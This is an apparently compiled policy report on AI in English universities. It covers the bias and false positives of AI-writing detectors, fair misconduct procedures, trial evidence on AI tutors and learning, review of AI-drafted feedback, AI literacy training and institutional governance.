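The best-known evidence of bias comes from 2023, when researchers ran seven detectors on 91 English-test essays by Chinese students and 88 essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3 per cent of the Chinese students' essays and 5.1 per cent of the Americans'. According to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), using ChatGPT to enrich the Chinese students' vocabulary reduced false flags, and simplifying the Americans' vocabulary increased them. This suggests that the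 detectors flagged essays for limited vocabulary.

Al Ali and colleagues ran Plagramme on the same essays and found a smaller but still serious gap, 23.1 per cent against none. They found no consistent bias in Czech, where Plagramme flagged 2 per cent of essays by second-language writers and 1 per cent of those by native speakers. They suggest that second-language writers make more grammatical errors in Czech, which make the text less predictable. The Czech result is a reason not to assume every detector is biased in every language, but it does not remove the risk of bias against Chinese students writing in English.

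Comparing two groups of people also mixes the effects of language with those of age and topic. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) avoided this in *Style as a Confound* by comparing 135,389 documents by second-language writers with professionally edited versions of the same documents. On documents from before ChatGPT, editing cut one detector's false positive rate from 16.7 to 7.6 per cent but raised another's from 25.2 to 31.6 per cent. Across the 13 detectors, the rate for the unedited documents ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. Jeong works for the editing company that supplied the documents, and the team tested publicly available detectors, not the main commercial ones. Still, the range shows that an institution needs evidence about the exact product it uses.

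Turnitin says it found a significant difference between native and second-language writers only in texts under 300 words, and most university essays are longer than that. This is the company's account of its own product, so it needs independent confirmation.

The evidence on autistic students is weaker. Chambers and Kelley ran a detector from 2019 on about 60,000 Reddit posts, and it flagged 1.9 per cent of those from autism forums and 1.5 per cent of the others. The difference is small, the researchers could not confirm who was autistic, and the detector is long out of date.

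### What a flag is worth

In an invented example, 1,000 students each submit a script, and 100 of the scripts break the rules on AI. A detector catches 80 per cent of those 100 and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other 900.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the rules | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Kept to the rules | 18 | 882 | 900 |
| Total | 98 | 902 | 1,000 |

Of the 98 flagged scripts, 18 belong to innocent students, or about 18 per cent. A lecturer who knew only that the false positive rate was 2 per cent might wrongly assume that a flagged student was 98 per cent likely to be guilty. The share of flagged students who are innocent also depends on how common cheating is. If only 20 students had broken the rules, the detector would flag 16 of them and about 20 innocent students, so more than half of the accusations would be false.

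This example assumes that none of the 900 students who followed the rules used AI. Suppose instead that 200 of them used it to polish their wording, as the rules allowed, and that the detector flags 60 per cent of their scripts. The detector would then flag 120 of these students, 14 of the other 700 and the same 80 rule-breakers. Of the 214 flagged students, 134 would have done nothing wrong.

The 60 per cent figure is invented but plausible, since Karr and colleagues found that detectors flagged between 38 and 80 per cent of abstracts that AI had lightly rewritten. They treat these abstracts as a stand-in for permitted help, but they asked Gemini to rewrite the prose, not just correct the grammar, and many universities would forbid that. The flags were still accurate, because AI had changed the wording, but a detector score can't show whether a university allowed the change or whose ideas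 the text contains.

Investigating every flag also takes a lot of staff time. If each case took three hours, an illustrative figure, the original 98 flags would take 294 staff hours, and 20 rule-breakers would still go undetected.

### A fair misconduct procedure

The OIA's *Good disciplinary procedures* puts the burden of proof on the institution, so students do not have to prove that they wrote their own work. The usual standard of proof is the balance of probabilities, which means the institution must show that misconduct is more likely than not to have happened.

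A flag alone does not meet that standard, even though about 82 per cent of flagged students in the first version of the example had broken the rules. The OIA says the standard requires supporting evidence and more than a belief that something is likely to have happened, so the institution has to find evidence about the individual student. The flag does not provide this, because it is the same for the 18 innocent students as for the 80 who broke the rules. A real institution also does not know how many students broke the rules, and that 82 per cent would fall below half if enough students had used AI legitimately.

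The university or college first tells the student in writing which offence it suspects and why, and shares its evidence, including any detector report. An early meeting may settle the matter if the allegation was a mistake or the student admits a minor breach. If staff later discover a different offence, they should give the student a chance to answer that too, as the OIA advises in *Academic misconduct*.

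Notes, drafts and a file's editing history can show how the work developed. Staff may also compare the work with the student's earlier assignments, but they have to say which ones. In one of the OIA's case summaries, *AI and academic misconduct*, a panel compared an autistic student's essay with other work that it had not shared with the student. It also failed to properly consider the student's evidence of planning. The OIA upheld the student's complaint, and the university cleared the student when it reconsidered the case.

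Universities need to explain their decisions even when the evidence looks damning. Chatbots sometimes invent references, and another university relied heavily on false references in a postgraduate's essay as evidence of AI use. The student said they had recorded their sources wrongly, and supplied the correct ones along with earlier drafts. The OIA was concerned that the university had not shown why it found this unpersuasive, and the university agreed to start again.

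An interview, or viva, can test whether students understand what they submitted. The OIA says the viva should also let students explain how they prepared the work, and staff should allow for the time since the students wrote it. In one case, a university relied on the viva alone, although the student said a long delay had affected their memory. The university had shared none of its evidence beforehand and did not properly address the student's belief that they could use Grammarly, a writing tool, because English was not their first language. The OIA upheld the student's complaint.

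Accurate records also matter. Another international student said in a viva that they had used Google to look up synonyms. The university later described this as an admission of using AI to translate and paraphrase, which the transcript did not support. The OIA also criticised the university for not considering whether Turnitin might be less reliable for second-language writers. It upheld only part of the complaint, because the university had reasonably found that the student had received too much help from another person.

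Serious cases should go to a hearing before people with no earlier involvement. According to the OIA's *Part A*, many institutions find misconduct whether or not the student meant to cheat, but intent usually still affects the penalty. The panel should explain why a lighter penalty would not be enough, and consider the penalty's effects, such as the loss of a visa. Imperial College London recorded 14 AI cases in 2024/25 and found 12 proven. Three of those students received zero for the whole year and one was expelled.

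Students can appeal on grounds such as an unfair procedure, new evidence or a disproportionate penalty. The institution should normally finish the process, including the appeal, within 90 days. The student then has 12 months to complain to the OIA for free. The OIA cannot overrule academic judgement, such as whether a student's notes support their account. It can decide that the process was unfair or the decision unreasonable, and it often recommends that the institution reconsider the case. The institution's own panel is therefore usually the student's best chance of a correct decision.

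Critics disagree about whether AI detectors should have any part in misconduct investigations. Grundy argues in *The Unfairness of AI-Flagged Academic Misconduct Investigations in UK Universities* that a flag can taint the whole investigation that follows. Aformeziem (2026), in *Catching the wrong students*, wants universities to stop using detectors as primary evidence until independent researchers have validated them. The OIA has reviewed cases that began with a Turnitin flag without objecting to the flag itself, but it expects decision-makers to understand the software's limits and weigh the flag against other evidence. Aformeziem's proposal is close to that position, and universities would lose little by adopting it, since a flag alone should not be enough to find a student guilty.

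### Fear and concealment

Students told the QAA that they feared false accusations even when they had not used AI, and some knew people who added mistakes to their work to make it look human. Adding mistakes might fool a detector based on perplexity, because errors make text less predictable, but it may do nothing against newer detectors and could lose the student marks. A frightened student might even run their own essay through a humaniser, and so actually break the rules on AI use.

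Some students are also reluctant to declare even permitted AI use because they fear how staff might react, the QAA found. Their caution makes sense, since admissions officers in an experiment by Isley and colleagues gave lower ratings to essays they thought AI had written. A department could reduce this risk by withholding declarations from markers until they have recorded a mark, unless AI use is part of what they are assessing.

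Students also complained to the QAA that classmates who broke the rules went unpunished, and they wanted effective deterrents. Dropping the rules altogether would therefore not restore trust. Secure assessment deals with this problem better than detection because it protects honest students without requiring accusations.

The OIA considers it good practice to respond to a minor or first breach by teaching students what they did wrong instead of punishing them. This is important for unsupervised coursework, because students have more reason to be open about a doubtful use of AI if they expect a conversation with their tutor than if they expect a mark of zero.

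## Using AI in teaching, feedback and study

According to the summary of *Making AI work for students*, students use AI to write coursework, but also to explain difficult concepts, summarise long documents, write practice questions and help with revision. Fleming and Harrison-Graves report that many liked how easily they could ask it questions and test ideas. Students can use a chatbot at any hour, without classmates hearing their questions.

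Staff use of AI varies much more. Some lecturers in the research had built AI into their courses, activities and materials, while others used it very little or not at all. QS's *Generative AI In Higher Education*, an international survey by a university rankings company, found that 67 per cent of academics used generative AI at least weekly. But QS counted use for research and administration as well as teaching, so the 67 per cent would include a lecturer who uses a chatbot every day for emails but never for teaching.

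Students who feel pressured to use AI, even when they doubt that it helps them learn, may overestimate what they would lose without it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) asked American undergraduates who had studied a topic without AI how much it would have raised their test scores. On average, the students overestimated the gain.

### Support or substitute

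According to McVitty's summary of the findings, AI in learning is a problem when it replaces thinking rather than supporting it. The OfS and Advance HE warn that cognitive offloading can remove the "productive struggle" through which people develop knowledge and skills.

People can hold only a few things in mind at once, so offloading a minor task to a tool can free up attention for the main one. *Access Timing as Scaffolding* (2026) describes this benefit alongside the risk that people who offload will remember less and get worse at analysis.

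What a student loses by using AI depends largely on which part of the work they hand over. A law student who has a chatbot summarise a 60-page judgment loses little if they only need to know who won. But if the seminar is meant to teach students to find the court's reasoning in a long judgment, they miss that practice. A student who writes their own summary first has still done the work, and may discover something they missed when they compare it with the chatbot's.

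Students can't always tell which of these they are doing. One student quoted in HEPI's *Student Generative Artificial Intelligence Survey 2026* (2026) could tell, and said "I'm not using my brain at all." But a clear explanation from a chatbot can leave students feeling that they understand a topic they couldn't explain themselves. The Decoder's *95% of UK students now use AI* describes a case study at Queen Mary University of London, in which medical students who practised clinical exercises with AI and no human feedback performed worst and felt most confident. This is only one case study, and weaker students may have been more likely to rely on AI.

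### Ordinary chatbots

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises a 2025 trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school pupils in Turkey. Some pupils had unrestricted access to GPT-4 while practising maths, and others had none. Those with GPT-4 scored 48 per cent higher than the others during practice but 17 per cent lower in the examination, which everyone took without it.

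Other experiments have found similar losses. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), participants who used ChatGPT averaged 89 per cent on a programming assessment, compared with 69 per cent for those without it, but the ChatGPT users retained less of the material. In three experiments by Liu and colleagues (2026), AI improved people's performance in maths and reading while they had it, but afterwards they gave up sooner on unaided tasks and did worse at them.

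Contractor and Reyes, however, found a gain. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. They randomly chose the sessions in which students could use AI and provided those students with ChatGPT running GPT-4o. All the students then took a test without AI, and another about a week later.

The students who could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test than the others, who averaged 56.3 per cent. A week later the gap was 3.9 points. These gains are modest, since the first test had five questions and 7.2 points is about a third of a question. But the students who had access to AI also wrote better essays in the second session, when they no longer had it.

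The two trials probably had different results because the learners were doing different things. Pupils learn to solve maths problems by solving them, so a chatbot that supplies the solution takes away that practice. Someone who knows nothing about carbon capture can learn a lot from an explanation, and explaining concepts was the most common use of ChatGPT in the Middlebury experiment.

The time limit may also have helped. The students with AI access spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching. At home, they might have just finished early. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* examined this using records of millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform, and concluded that generative AI had reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and how much they learned from them. The study did not assign anyone to use AI, so it is weaker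 evidence of cause than a trial, but it covers almost three years of ordinary use.

Contractor and Reyes also read the students' ChatGPT logs. They classed 61 per cent of AI users as working with it, 9 per cent as having it do the work, and 27 per cent as doing both. Students who had AI do the work submitted better essays at first, but a week later their unaided essays were no better than those of students who had never had access. This is weak support for the distinction between supporting and replacing thought. If half of the 211 students had access and 70 per cent of those used it, 9 per cent of the users is about seven people. Those students also chose how to use it, and may have been less interested in the topic from the start.

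GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old models. Newer ones explain things better and can also do more of a student's work, so the benefits or harms could be larger today.

### AI that teachers set up

Lecturers can change how a chatbot responds, for example by instructing it to ask for the student's own attempt before it helps. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of this approach at universities. The trial covered 7,200 students in 55 classes in subjects such as statistics, forecasting and data analysis, from spring 2025 to spring 2026. Lecturers designed whatever AI they thought would help their students, with technical support from the researchers. Nineteen classes had an AI coach that questioned students about their reasoning, and eight had role-plays with simulated people such as clients or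 managers.

Li and colleagues randomly chose which classes would get their AI immediately and which would wait a term. They then compared how far each group's results had changed from earlier years, using assessments that excluded AI, mostly supervised paper exams. Results rose by 0.26 standard deviations (a measure of how spread out the marks are) when the researchers compared classes and 0.32 when they compared students. The smaller figure would move an average student ahead of about 60 per cent of the comparison group.

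The 95 per cent confidence interval for the class comparison runs from 0.02 to 0.51, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger than the estimate. The trial also can't show which designs worked. Lecturers who spend weeks building a tool for a course may also teach that course better in other ways, which may explain some of the gain. Even so, the study comes closest to what an English university would want to know, because it followed whole courses and tested students unaided at the end.

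Students in the classes with AI did not rate their courses any higher, and Li and colleagues found no change in engagement measures such as attendance or completed homework. A university that judged its AI tools by student satisfaction would have missed the improvement. Marks for work done with AI would be a worse measure, since Bastani and colleagues' pupils did very well on such work but not in the examination.

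Three other trials compared AI tutors with human tutors or ordinary revision. *StudentBench* (2026) used questions from the GRE, an entrance test for graduate courses used mainly in the United States. The other two trials took place in schools. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) tested Medly, a commercial tutor, on GCSE science, and *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) tested LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, on maths.

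| Trial | Learners | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *StudentBench* | 2,383 students | Human tutoring, and no tutoring | AI and human tutoring gave equivalent gains |
| *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* | 929 pupils at the start, 644 at the end | Usual revision | 13.95 marks with AI, 11.39 without |
| *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* | 165 pupils in five UK schools | Human tutors alone | 66.2% success on new problems with LearnLM, 60.7% without |

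All three results are encouraging, but each study has a weakness. *StudentBench* counted two kinds of tutoring as equivalent if they differed by less than a quarter of a standard deviation, a margin almost as large as the gain in Li and colleagues' class comparison. In the GCSE trial, 33 per cent of the control group and 28 per cent of the Medly group dropped out. The trial overstates Medly's benefit if the control group lost mostly strong pupils, and understates it if the group lost mostly weak ones. Google and Eedi, the maths platform that hosted the LearnLM trial, were testing their own product. The human tutors praised how well LearnLM drafted questions, so they seem to have been involved in the AI sessions too.

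*Who should decide what AI does in the lecture hall?* (Bond and Sheba, 2026) describes Duologue, a tool that City St George's, University of London, has built on similar principles. Duologue starts by asking the student a question. The student types an answer, and Duologue asks a follow-up question that tests the reasoning. It does not mark the answer right or wrong or supply a model answer. If a student is struggling, it breaks the idea into smaller steps. This design makes it hard for students to get Duologue to do the thinking for them, though they could paste its questions into another chatbot. Bond and Sheba were involved in the project and give no figures on learning.

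The university could get those figures by copying Li and colleagues' method. It could give Duologue to a random half of a module's seminar groups in the autumn and to the rest in the spring, so no student would go without it for more than a term. It could compare the two halves' results in a supervised January examination.

Feedback that prompts students to think about their own learning may also help. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people practised fractions online with an AI assistant and then took a test without it. This kind of feedback made them less likely to take answers from the assistant. The task was only ten fraction problems, so the result may not apply to a degree module, but a lecturer could easily try the same idea by asking students to predict their score on a short unaided quiz and then take it.

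None of this will help much if assessment rewards students for having AI do the work. In *Trained to stop learning*, Wonkhe concluded that assessment design, more than AI policy, determines whether students use AI to learn or to produce work. A student who has a Socratic tutor but also has an unsupervised essay due tomorrow has a strong reason to use a different AI tool to write it.

The evidence is also much better for adding AI to teaching than for replacing teaching with it. The London School of Innovation began offering master's programmes in 2026 in which AI tutors deliver most of each module, according to the House of Lords Library. The school's director of education argues that this is more flexible and engaging than lectures and gives staff more time for one-to-one sessions. This approach might work, but none of these trials tested anything like it, and the lecturers in Li and colleagues'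 trial were still teaching their courses.

### Disabled students and second-language speakers

The OfS and Advance HE were right to say only that AI "may" particularly help disabled students and second-language speakers, because the evidence for this comes mainly from students' own accounts.

IHE's *AI Project Report* (2026) describes a small focus group on AI held by the student advisory board of IHE, which represents independent higher education providers. Some students said AI helped them stay focused and avoid "rabbit holes" when doing research, which they thought especially valuable for people with ADHD. Others used it to break large tasks into steps or to get past language barriers. Students can judge well whether a tool makes studying less exhausting, but they are much less able to judge whether it helps them learn more.

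There is good reason to expect some benefit. A student with ADHD who has a chatbot turn a cell biology assignment into a week's plan still has to learn the cell biology, but they offload the planning, which may be what stops them from starting. A Chinese economics student who has a chatbot explain a lecture in Mandarin may understand the economics much sooner, but they get less practice at following economics in English, which they will need in seminars. Going back to the English after the Mandarin explanation would help.

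AI summaries are riskier. A dyslexic student might use one to get a first idea of a long article and then read the important parts with text-to-speech software. But if they read only the summary, they will know less about the article than their classmates and won't know what the summary left out. Using AI doesn't always improve access for disabled students, and a disability adviser can help a student work out whether they are using summaries to support their reading or replace it.

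Only a large trial could measure the benefit. With one student in five reporting a disability, an experiment the size of Contractor and Reyes's would include about 42 disabled students, or 21 in each group, and their disabilities would vary widely. A trial with 7,200 students might include more than 1,400 disabled students, enough to check whether they gained more than others, provided the universities recorded which students were disabled.

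AI could also widen gaps between students. One member of the IHE group said that the paywall on better tools "might close the playing field, but it doesn't level it". The Decoder reports that students from wealthier households use AI more often. A university that recommends AI to disabled students therefore needs to provide a suitable tool, or only those who can pay will benefit.

### Lecturers' use of AI

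When lecturers use AI to make teaching materials, mistakes in those materials reach more people than a student's mistakes do. If an AI-written quiz marks a wrong answer as correct, every student on the module may learn it. Using AI can also make materials worse without introducing errors, for example if a lecturer replaces a case from their own research with a generic one from a chatbot.

The report warns that heavy, undeclared use of AI "risks reducing the quality of teaching" and weakening trust in academic standards, above all where institutions and academics are not open about it. Goodman (2026) quotes the warning in *Use of AI in university coursework making it almost impossible to assess*, an article mainly about students' coursework, but the mention of teaching quality suggests that the warning also concerns staff.

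Undeclared use of AI by staff is especially awkward when the same staff restrict students' use of it. *Staff perceptions of AI 2025* (2025), by Jisc, which provides digital services to UK education, found that staff were uneasy about being told to use AI in their work while limiting its use by students. It also found that most were teaching themselves and experimenting before their institution had given any guidance. Different rules for staff and students can be consistent, since a lecturer who drafts a quiz with AI isn't doing it to learn the subject. But the lecturer has to explain this to students, which is hard to do once they have discovered the AI use for themselves.

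"Making AI work for students" recommends that institutions assure the quality of AI-supported materials and feedback, oversee the use of AI in feedback, and tell students where and how staff used AI. Checking a quiz is simple but slow, because the lecturer has to answer every question without looking at the AI's answers and then compare the two. For slides, the lecturer checks each fact, opens each reference, and considers whether the examples suit the course.

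Staff can tell students in one line how they used AI to make teaching material. The *SSSP AI Guidance Document*, for staff in London Metropolitan University's School of Social Sciences and Professions, includes an "AI Assisted Material Logo". A logo is quick to add, but on its own it can't show which part AI produced or whether anyone checked it. A note such as "AI drafted questions 1 to 12, and I checked every answer" would be more useful to a student who gets question 7 wrong and suspects the quiz is wrong.

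Feedback needs more care because it concerns one person's work. In an Oxford University Press survey, only 26 per cent of students said they would be comfortable receiving AI feedback on their work. They might feel differently about comments that a lecturer has checked. Some lecturers in Li and colleagues' study used AI to give feedback on practice work that would otherwise have received none. On assessed work, students also need to trust the mark. The lecturer should decide that mark, because the agreement between AI and human marks varies.

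### Checking one set of AI-drafted feedback

The *AI Practitioner Guide* from ASIC, an education accreditation body, says a person must review any feedback AI helps to write, because otherwise it may be generic, inaccurate or distorted. The following invented example shows what a review might involve. A second-year geography student has written a 1,500-word report on whether a town should build a flood barrier.

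Before opening any AI tool, the lecturer reads the student's report, decides on a mark of 58 and notes the three most important points, including that the student used rainfall data for the wrong river. Making notes first matters because a fluent draft can easily change a reader's mind about work they have only skimmed. The notes also give the lecturer something to check the draft against.

The lecturer then removes the student's name and gives the report, the marking criteria and the notes to a tool that the university has approved for student work. The lecturer compares every sentence of the tool's draft with the report.

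| In the AI draft | What the lecturer finds | What the lecturer does |
|---|---|---|
| "You make good use of Okafor (2021)." | The report never cites Okafor | Deletes it |
| "You correctly show that the barrier cuts the yearly flood risk by 40 per cent." | The risk falls from 3 to 2 per cent, a cut of a third | Corrects it and shows the working |
| "You should consider maintenance costs." | The student does so on page 4 | Comments on what page 4 says |
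| "This is an outstanding critical analysis." | The mark is 58, and most of the report is description | Points to a paragraph that describes without evaluating |
| "Develop your argument further." | The comment would fit any report | Names the claim that needs more evidence |
| A rewritten conclusion | The student could paste it into their next draft without thinking | Replaces it with a question about the conclusion |

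The draft also leaves out the rainfall data, which was in the notes. Omissions are easy to miss because there is no false sentence to notice, so the lecturer makes sure every point in the notes appears in the draft. They also delete a remark about the student's "awkward English" because the marking criteria don't cover style and the meaning was clear.

Finally, the lecturer reads the comments as the student would, to check that they explain why the mark was 58 and what to do differently next time. If they do, the lecturer adds: "AI drafted these comments from my notes; I read your report, set the mark and checked every comment."

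For a whole class, the lecturer should also read about ten sets of comments side by side. If seven praise a "clear and logical structure", the tool is probably producing stock phrases, even if each set looks personal on its own. A colleague can check another sample against the students' work, which gives the department some evidence that staff reviewed the feedback.

This checking uses up much of the time AI saves. Suppose a lecturer has 120 reports, and writing comments from scratch takes ten minutes each, while checking and correcting an AI draft takes six. Reading and marking take the same time either way. AI then saves four minutes per report, or eight hours in total. A lecturer who claims to have saved 18 hours would have spent only one minute on each draft, which isn't long enough to find that the student never cited Okafor.

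## Training people and managing AI across an institution

A lecturer can catch an invented reference in AI-drafted feedback only if they know that chatbots invent references. Staff and students both need this kind of knowledge. Someone at the institution also has to decide how to provide it, which AI tools to pay for and what data people may enter into them.

### What AI literacy includes

The OfS and Advance HE define AI literacy by its purpose, so institutions have to work out what to teach. Lima do Nascimento (2026), in *Every student needs a minimum AI requirement*, gives a more practical list of what students should be able to do: expose a false citation, recognise when a chatbot is merely agreeing with them, tell evidence from fluent but invented claims, and judge when not to use AI.

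These general skills help in any subject. A history student and a nursing student can both learn in an hour to check that every reference a chatbot gives them exists. Judging whether a chatbot has summarised an article fairly is much harder, because it takes knowledge of the subject. *AI strategy has the wrong address* (Bobula, 2026) gives two examples of skills learned through a discipline: an accountancy student repeatedly checks figures that AI has extracted against the source documents, and a law student checks AI case summaries against the judgments. The law student learns where AI falls short in law, which a general course could not cover in any depth.

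Staff need these skills and also have to teach them. In HEPI's essay collection *AI and the Future of Universities* (2025), Borthwick sets out six principles for AI literacy. Two are that people should understand how language models work and how AI affects society. The other four are mostly about institutional practice. Staff should develop training together, explain what part AI plays in learning outcomes, be open about their own use of AI, and keep up as the tools change.

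Students told the QAA they wanted to learn about the ethical and environmental effects of AI so they could decide whether and how to use it. Staff in the same research admitted that institutions had too often told students what they could and couldn't do without teaching them to use the tools.

### How many students get help

Several surveys have asked students about support. *The Perfect Storm* compiles most of the figures below, but the figure on tools comes from HEPI.

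| Survey | What students reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Jisc, 2024/25 | Had received training or support in using AI appropriately and effectively | 24% |
| HEPI/Kortext, December 2025 | Had been given support to improve their AI literacy | 49% |
| HEPI/Kortext, December 2025 | Their institution provided AI tools | 38% |
| StudentXGenAI, autumn 2025 | Had enough guidance to use AI effectively in their studies | 41% |
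| StudentXGenAI, autumn 2025 | Had enough guidance to use AI effectively in their future careers | 23% |

Jisc and HEPI asked different students different questions, so the difference between 24 and 49 per cent doesn't show that support doubled in a year. StudentXGenAI used a stricter standard by asking about "enough" guidance. Comparing its two figures is more informative because they come from the same survey. They suggest that institutions prepare students much better for using AI in coursework than for using it in jobs.

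HEPI's poll supports this. Of the undergraduates polled, 68 per cent thought AI skills essential, but only 48 per cent felt that teaching staff were helping them develop these skills for their careers. Between 20 and 52 per cent therefore thought the skills essential but didn't feel that staff were helping, depending on how far the two groups overlap. Arts and humanities students were particularly likely to feel under-supported.

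The 38 per cent figure for tools may be an underestimate, because some students at universities that provide Microsoft Copilot through the ordinary student login probably don't know they have it. An email and a five-minute demonstration would fix that and cost far less than a new licence.

### What new students already know

A pilot of a national pre-arrival questionnaire gives the best picture of students before they start. The OfS funded it, and the University of East London led it with Advance HE and Jisc. More than 5,500 incoming undergraduates at 15 English institutions completed it in September 2025. Luckin reports in *What incoming students actually know about AI* that 60.6 per cent had used generative AI and 39 per cent had no experience of it.

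Many of the users also had little experience. An analysis of their answers classed 48 per cent of them as light users, who had tried one or two applications. Together with the non-users, they make up about 68 per cent of all new students. But 18 per cent of users, or about 11 per cent of all new students, already had AI draft or rewrite their work. A first-year lecturer may therefore teach students who have never used a chatbot alongside others who rely on one to write.

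Subject was the strongest demographic predictor of generative AI use. In mathematical sciences 77.8 per cent had used it, compared with 36.8 per cent in languages and area studies. If two first-year classes of 100 had those rates, a lecturer who skipped the basics would teach over the heads of about 22 students in the mathematics class and 63 in the languages class.

The questionnaire covered only 15 institutions, and the students who arrived in September 2026 have probably used AI more than the respondents had. Nearly all respondents who had used AI knew ChatGPT, but far fewer knew any other tool. Luckin argues that students who know one tool uncritically are dependent on it rather than AI-literate. The Open University's *A framework for the Learning and Teaching of Critical AI Literacy skills* (2025) divides critical AI literacy into levels, which suits a mixed intake better than a single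 standard lesson.

### Optional or compulsory training

Staff training in AI tends to be optional. The University of West London expects everyone to try AI in their work, but its *Policy and guidance for staff on the use of artificial intelligence (AI)* commits it only to offering basic training. McVitty describes take-up of AI support across the sector as variable. Of the 142 people interested enough to register for a week-long course on working with AI at the University of Hull, 42 completed it. Some of the other 100 may have attended only the sessions they needed, so the 30 per cent completion rate probably understates what people learned.

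Voluntary training has the same weakness for students. Lima do Nascimento, who teaches mathematics, expects an optional workshop to attract the students who are already best served, but not those most at risk of falling behind. Participants in the QAA's research thought mature students, neurodivergent students and those with vocational qualifications had more to learn about AI than others and stood to gain the most from it.

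A university can require staff to attend training, but it can't make them pay attention. A three-hour session for each of 900 teaching staff would take 2,700 hours of their time, and a slideshow about how language models work would waste most of it. The university would get more from the same hours if each lecturer tried one of their own assignments on a current chatbot and recorded the result. Lecturers would learn what AI can do in their subject, and the department would have a start on an audit of its assignments.

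Some institutions prefer incentives. HEPI's *From AI prohibition to integration* describes how Maynooth University in Ireland uses fellowships and changes to promotion routes, on the principle that "you can't herd cats but you can move their food". Incentives suit the development of new teaching, which needs enthusiasm. But they are a poor way to ensure that every marker understands the limits of AI detectors, because a marker who ignores the incentives may falsely accuse a student.

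### A separate course or part of each subject

The cheapest approach is to give everyone the same material. OCA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Policy* (2026) puts students' AI training in the student handbook and staff training on the intranet. Everyone can access the material, but an institution won't know who has read it unless it checks.

Bobula doubts that general courses work at all. He argues that students forget the prompting tips and the warning about invented facts within a month, but keep skills they have practised in their own subject. That is plausible, since people usually remember what they use, but he offers no figures. A university could test how much students retain by asking them to find five planted errors in a short AI-written text at the end of a general course, and again in a new text three months later.

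The two approaches also serve different purposes. A student who starts an essay in October needs to know by then that chatbots invent references and that the university has rules on AI, so a second-year module would come too late. Luckin therefore wants a basic introduction to be a standard part of induction, and HEPI recommends teaching AI skills at both general and subject level. Lima do Nascimento's proposed entitlement would come by the end of the first term and include subject-specific teaching on checking AI's output, disclosing its use, protecting data and the limits of the systems in that field. Students would also get to practise before any assessment that required or excluded AI.

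A short introduction for all students, followed by repeated practice within their subjects, looks like the best use of limited time. An hour in the first fortnight could cover the rules and the most common errors. After that, a chemistry student might check a chatbot's reaction mechanism against a textbook, and a French student might look for what a chatbot's translation of a poem leaves out.

### Whether to pay for everyone's tools

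HEPI recommends that institutions give all students access to AI tools where a course or assessment requires them or where they give an advantage. The second condition is much easier to meet, because a better chatbot may help with almost any piece of coursework. A university that followed the recommendation literally would therefore have to buy one for every student.

At a hypothetical price of £40 per student per year, a university with 18,000 students would pay £720,000 to provide a tool to everyone, but only £48,000 to provide it to 1,200 students whose modules required it. Under the cheaper option, other students would be left to use free versions or buy better ones themselves. Lima do Nascimento notes that HEPI's survey already found differences by social background in the use of tools for text, code and data analysis.

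Giving every student a licence narrows that gap but doesn't close it. One computer science student told the QAA that differences in basic digital skills might matter more than access to premium tools. If that is right, a university with £720,000 to spend might do more for disadvantaged students by providing a standard tool that comes with its existing software and spending the rest on teaching. Secure assessment would also reduce the advantage in marks that students can get from a paid subscription.

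### Students who refuse to use AI

Some students don't want to use AI tools at all. In the QAA's focus groups, these students gave environmental and ethical reasons, worried that AI was weakening their minds, or no longer trusted its answers. Participants from the arts and humanities were generally more cautious about AI or opposed to it, and some mentioned its effect on jobs in their fields.

Institutions differ over whether to allow an opt-out, and so did staff in the QAA's roundtables. Those who favoured requiring AI pointed to employers, and one participant thought employers clearly expect graduates to have these skills. Even some who sympathised with objectors doubted that an opt-out could last as AI spreads through universities and workplaces.

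The case for requiring AI is strong where using it is a learning outcome. A student on a module about managing AI in marketing can't show that they have met its outcomes without using AI. The university has a duty to tell students about this requirement before they choose the module. In most other modules AI is only a means to an end, and a lecturer who requires it has to explain what a student who objects would fail to learn by using another method.

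Students who object to using AI can often meet a learning outcome another way. If the outcome is to evaluate AI's output, the lecturer can hand out a printed chatbot answer for students to criticise, so an objector can do the same intellectual work without opening an account or using a chatbot. This won't satisfy someone who thinks the lecturer shouldn't have generated the answer either.

Students who are allowed to opt out of using AI may still find it hard to do so. One student told the QAA that many classmates had begun their degrees not wanting to use AI but came to rely on it as the work became more time-consuming. Another expected AI users to eventually have such an advantage that anyone who wanted to do well would have to use it too. A university that wants students to have a real choice therefore has to look at its workload and marking criteria as well as its AI policy.

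### Anglia Ruskin's Oversight Group and Hub

Fleming and Harrison-Graves find that individuals and departments drive most innovation. One exception they name is Anglia Ruskin University, which has launched an AI Oversight Group and an AI Hub. The university is a large-scale test of central coordination, with 41,500 students and four campuses, according to its *Institutional Context*.

In *ARU's AI Vision*, Anglia Ruskin University makes the two bodies jointly responsible for coordinating policy, standards, delivery and "risk appetite", meaning how much risk the university will accept. The Hub also looks ahead to changes in technology and regulation. The vision doesn't name the Oversight Group's members or chair, or explain which decisions the group makes itself and which it passes to others. It is also unclear whether a lecturer could appeal to the group or whether a student sits on it.

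Other universities are more specific about parts of this. The University of Manchester's *Transformation programme* has a university-wide AI strategy group with a named chair, and separate groups for research and for professional services, which are departments such as admissions and IT. Imperial's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy Committee* is a formal subcommittee of the university's management board, which gives it a clear route to the people who control budgets. The University of Liverpool's *Launching the hub* describes a single place for guidance and two working groups, one for the institution and one for education. Anglia Ruskin is therefore not the only university with central structures for AI, though a committee can exist for years without changing how anyone teaches.

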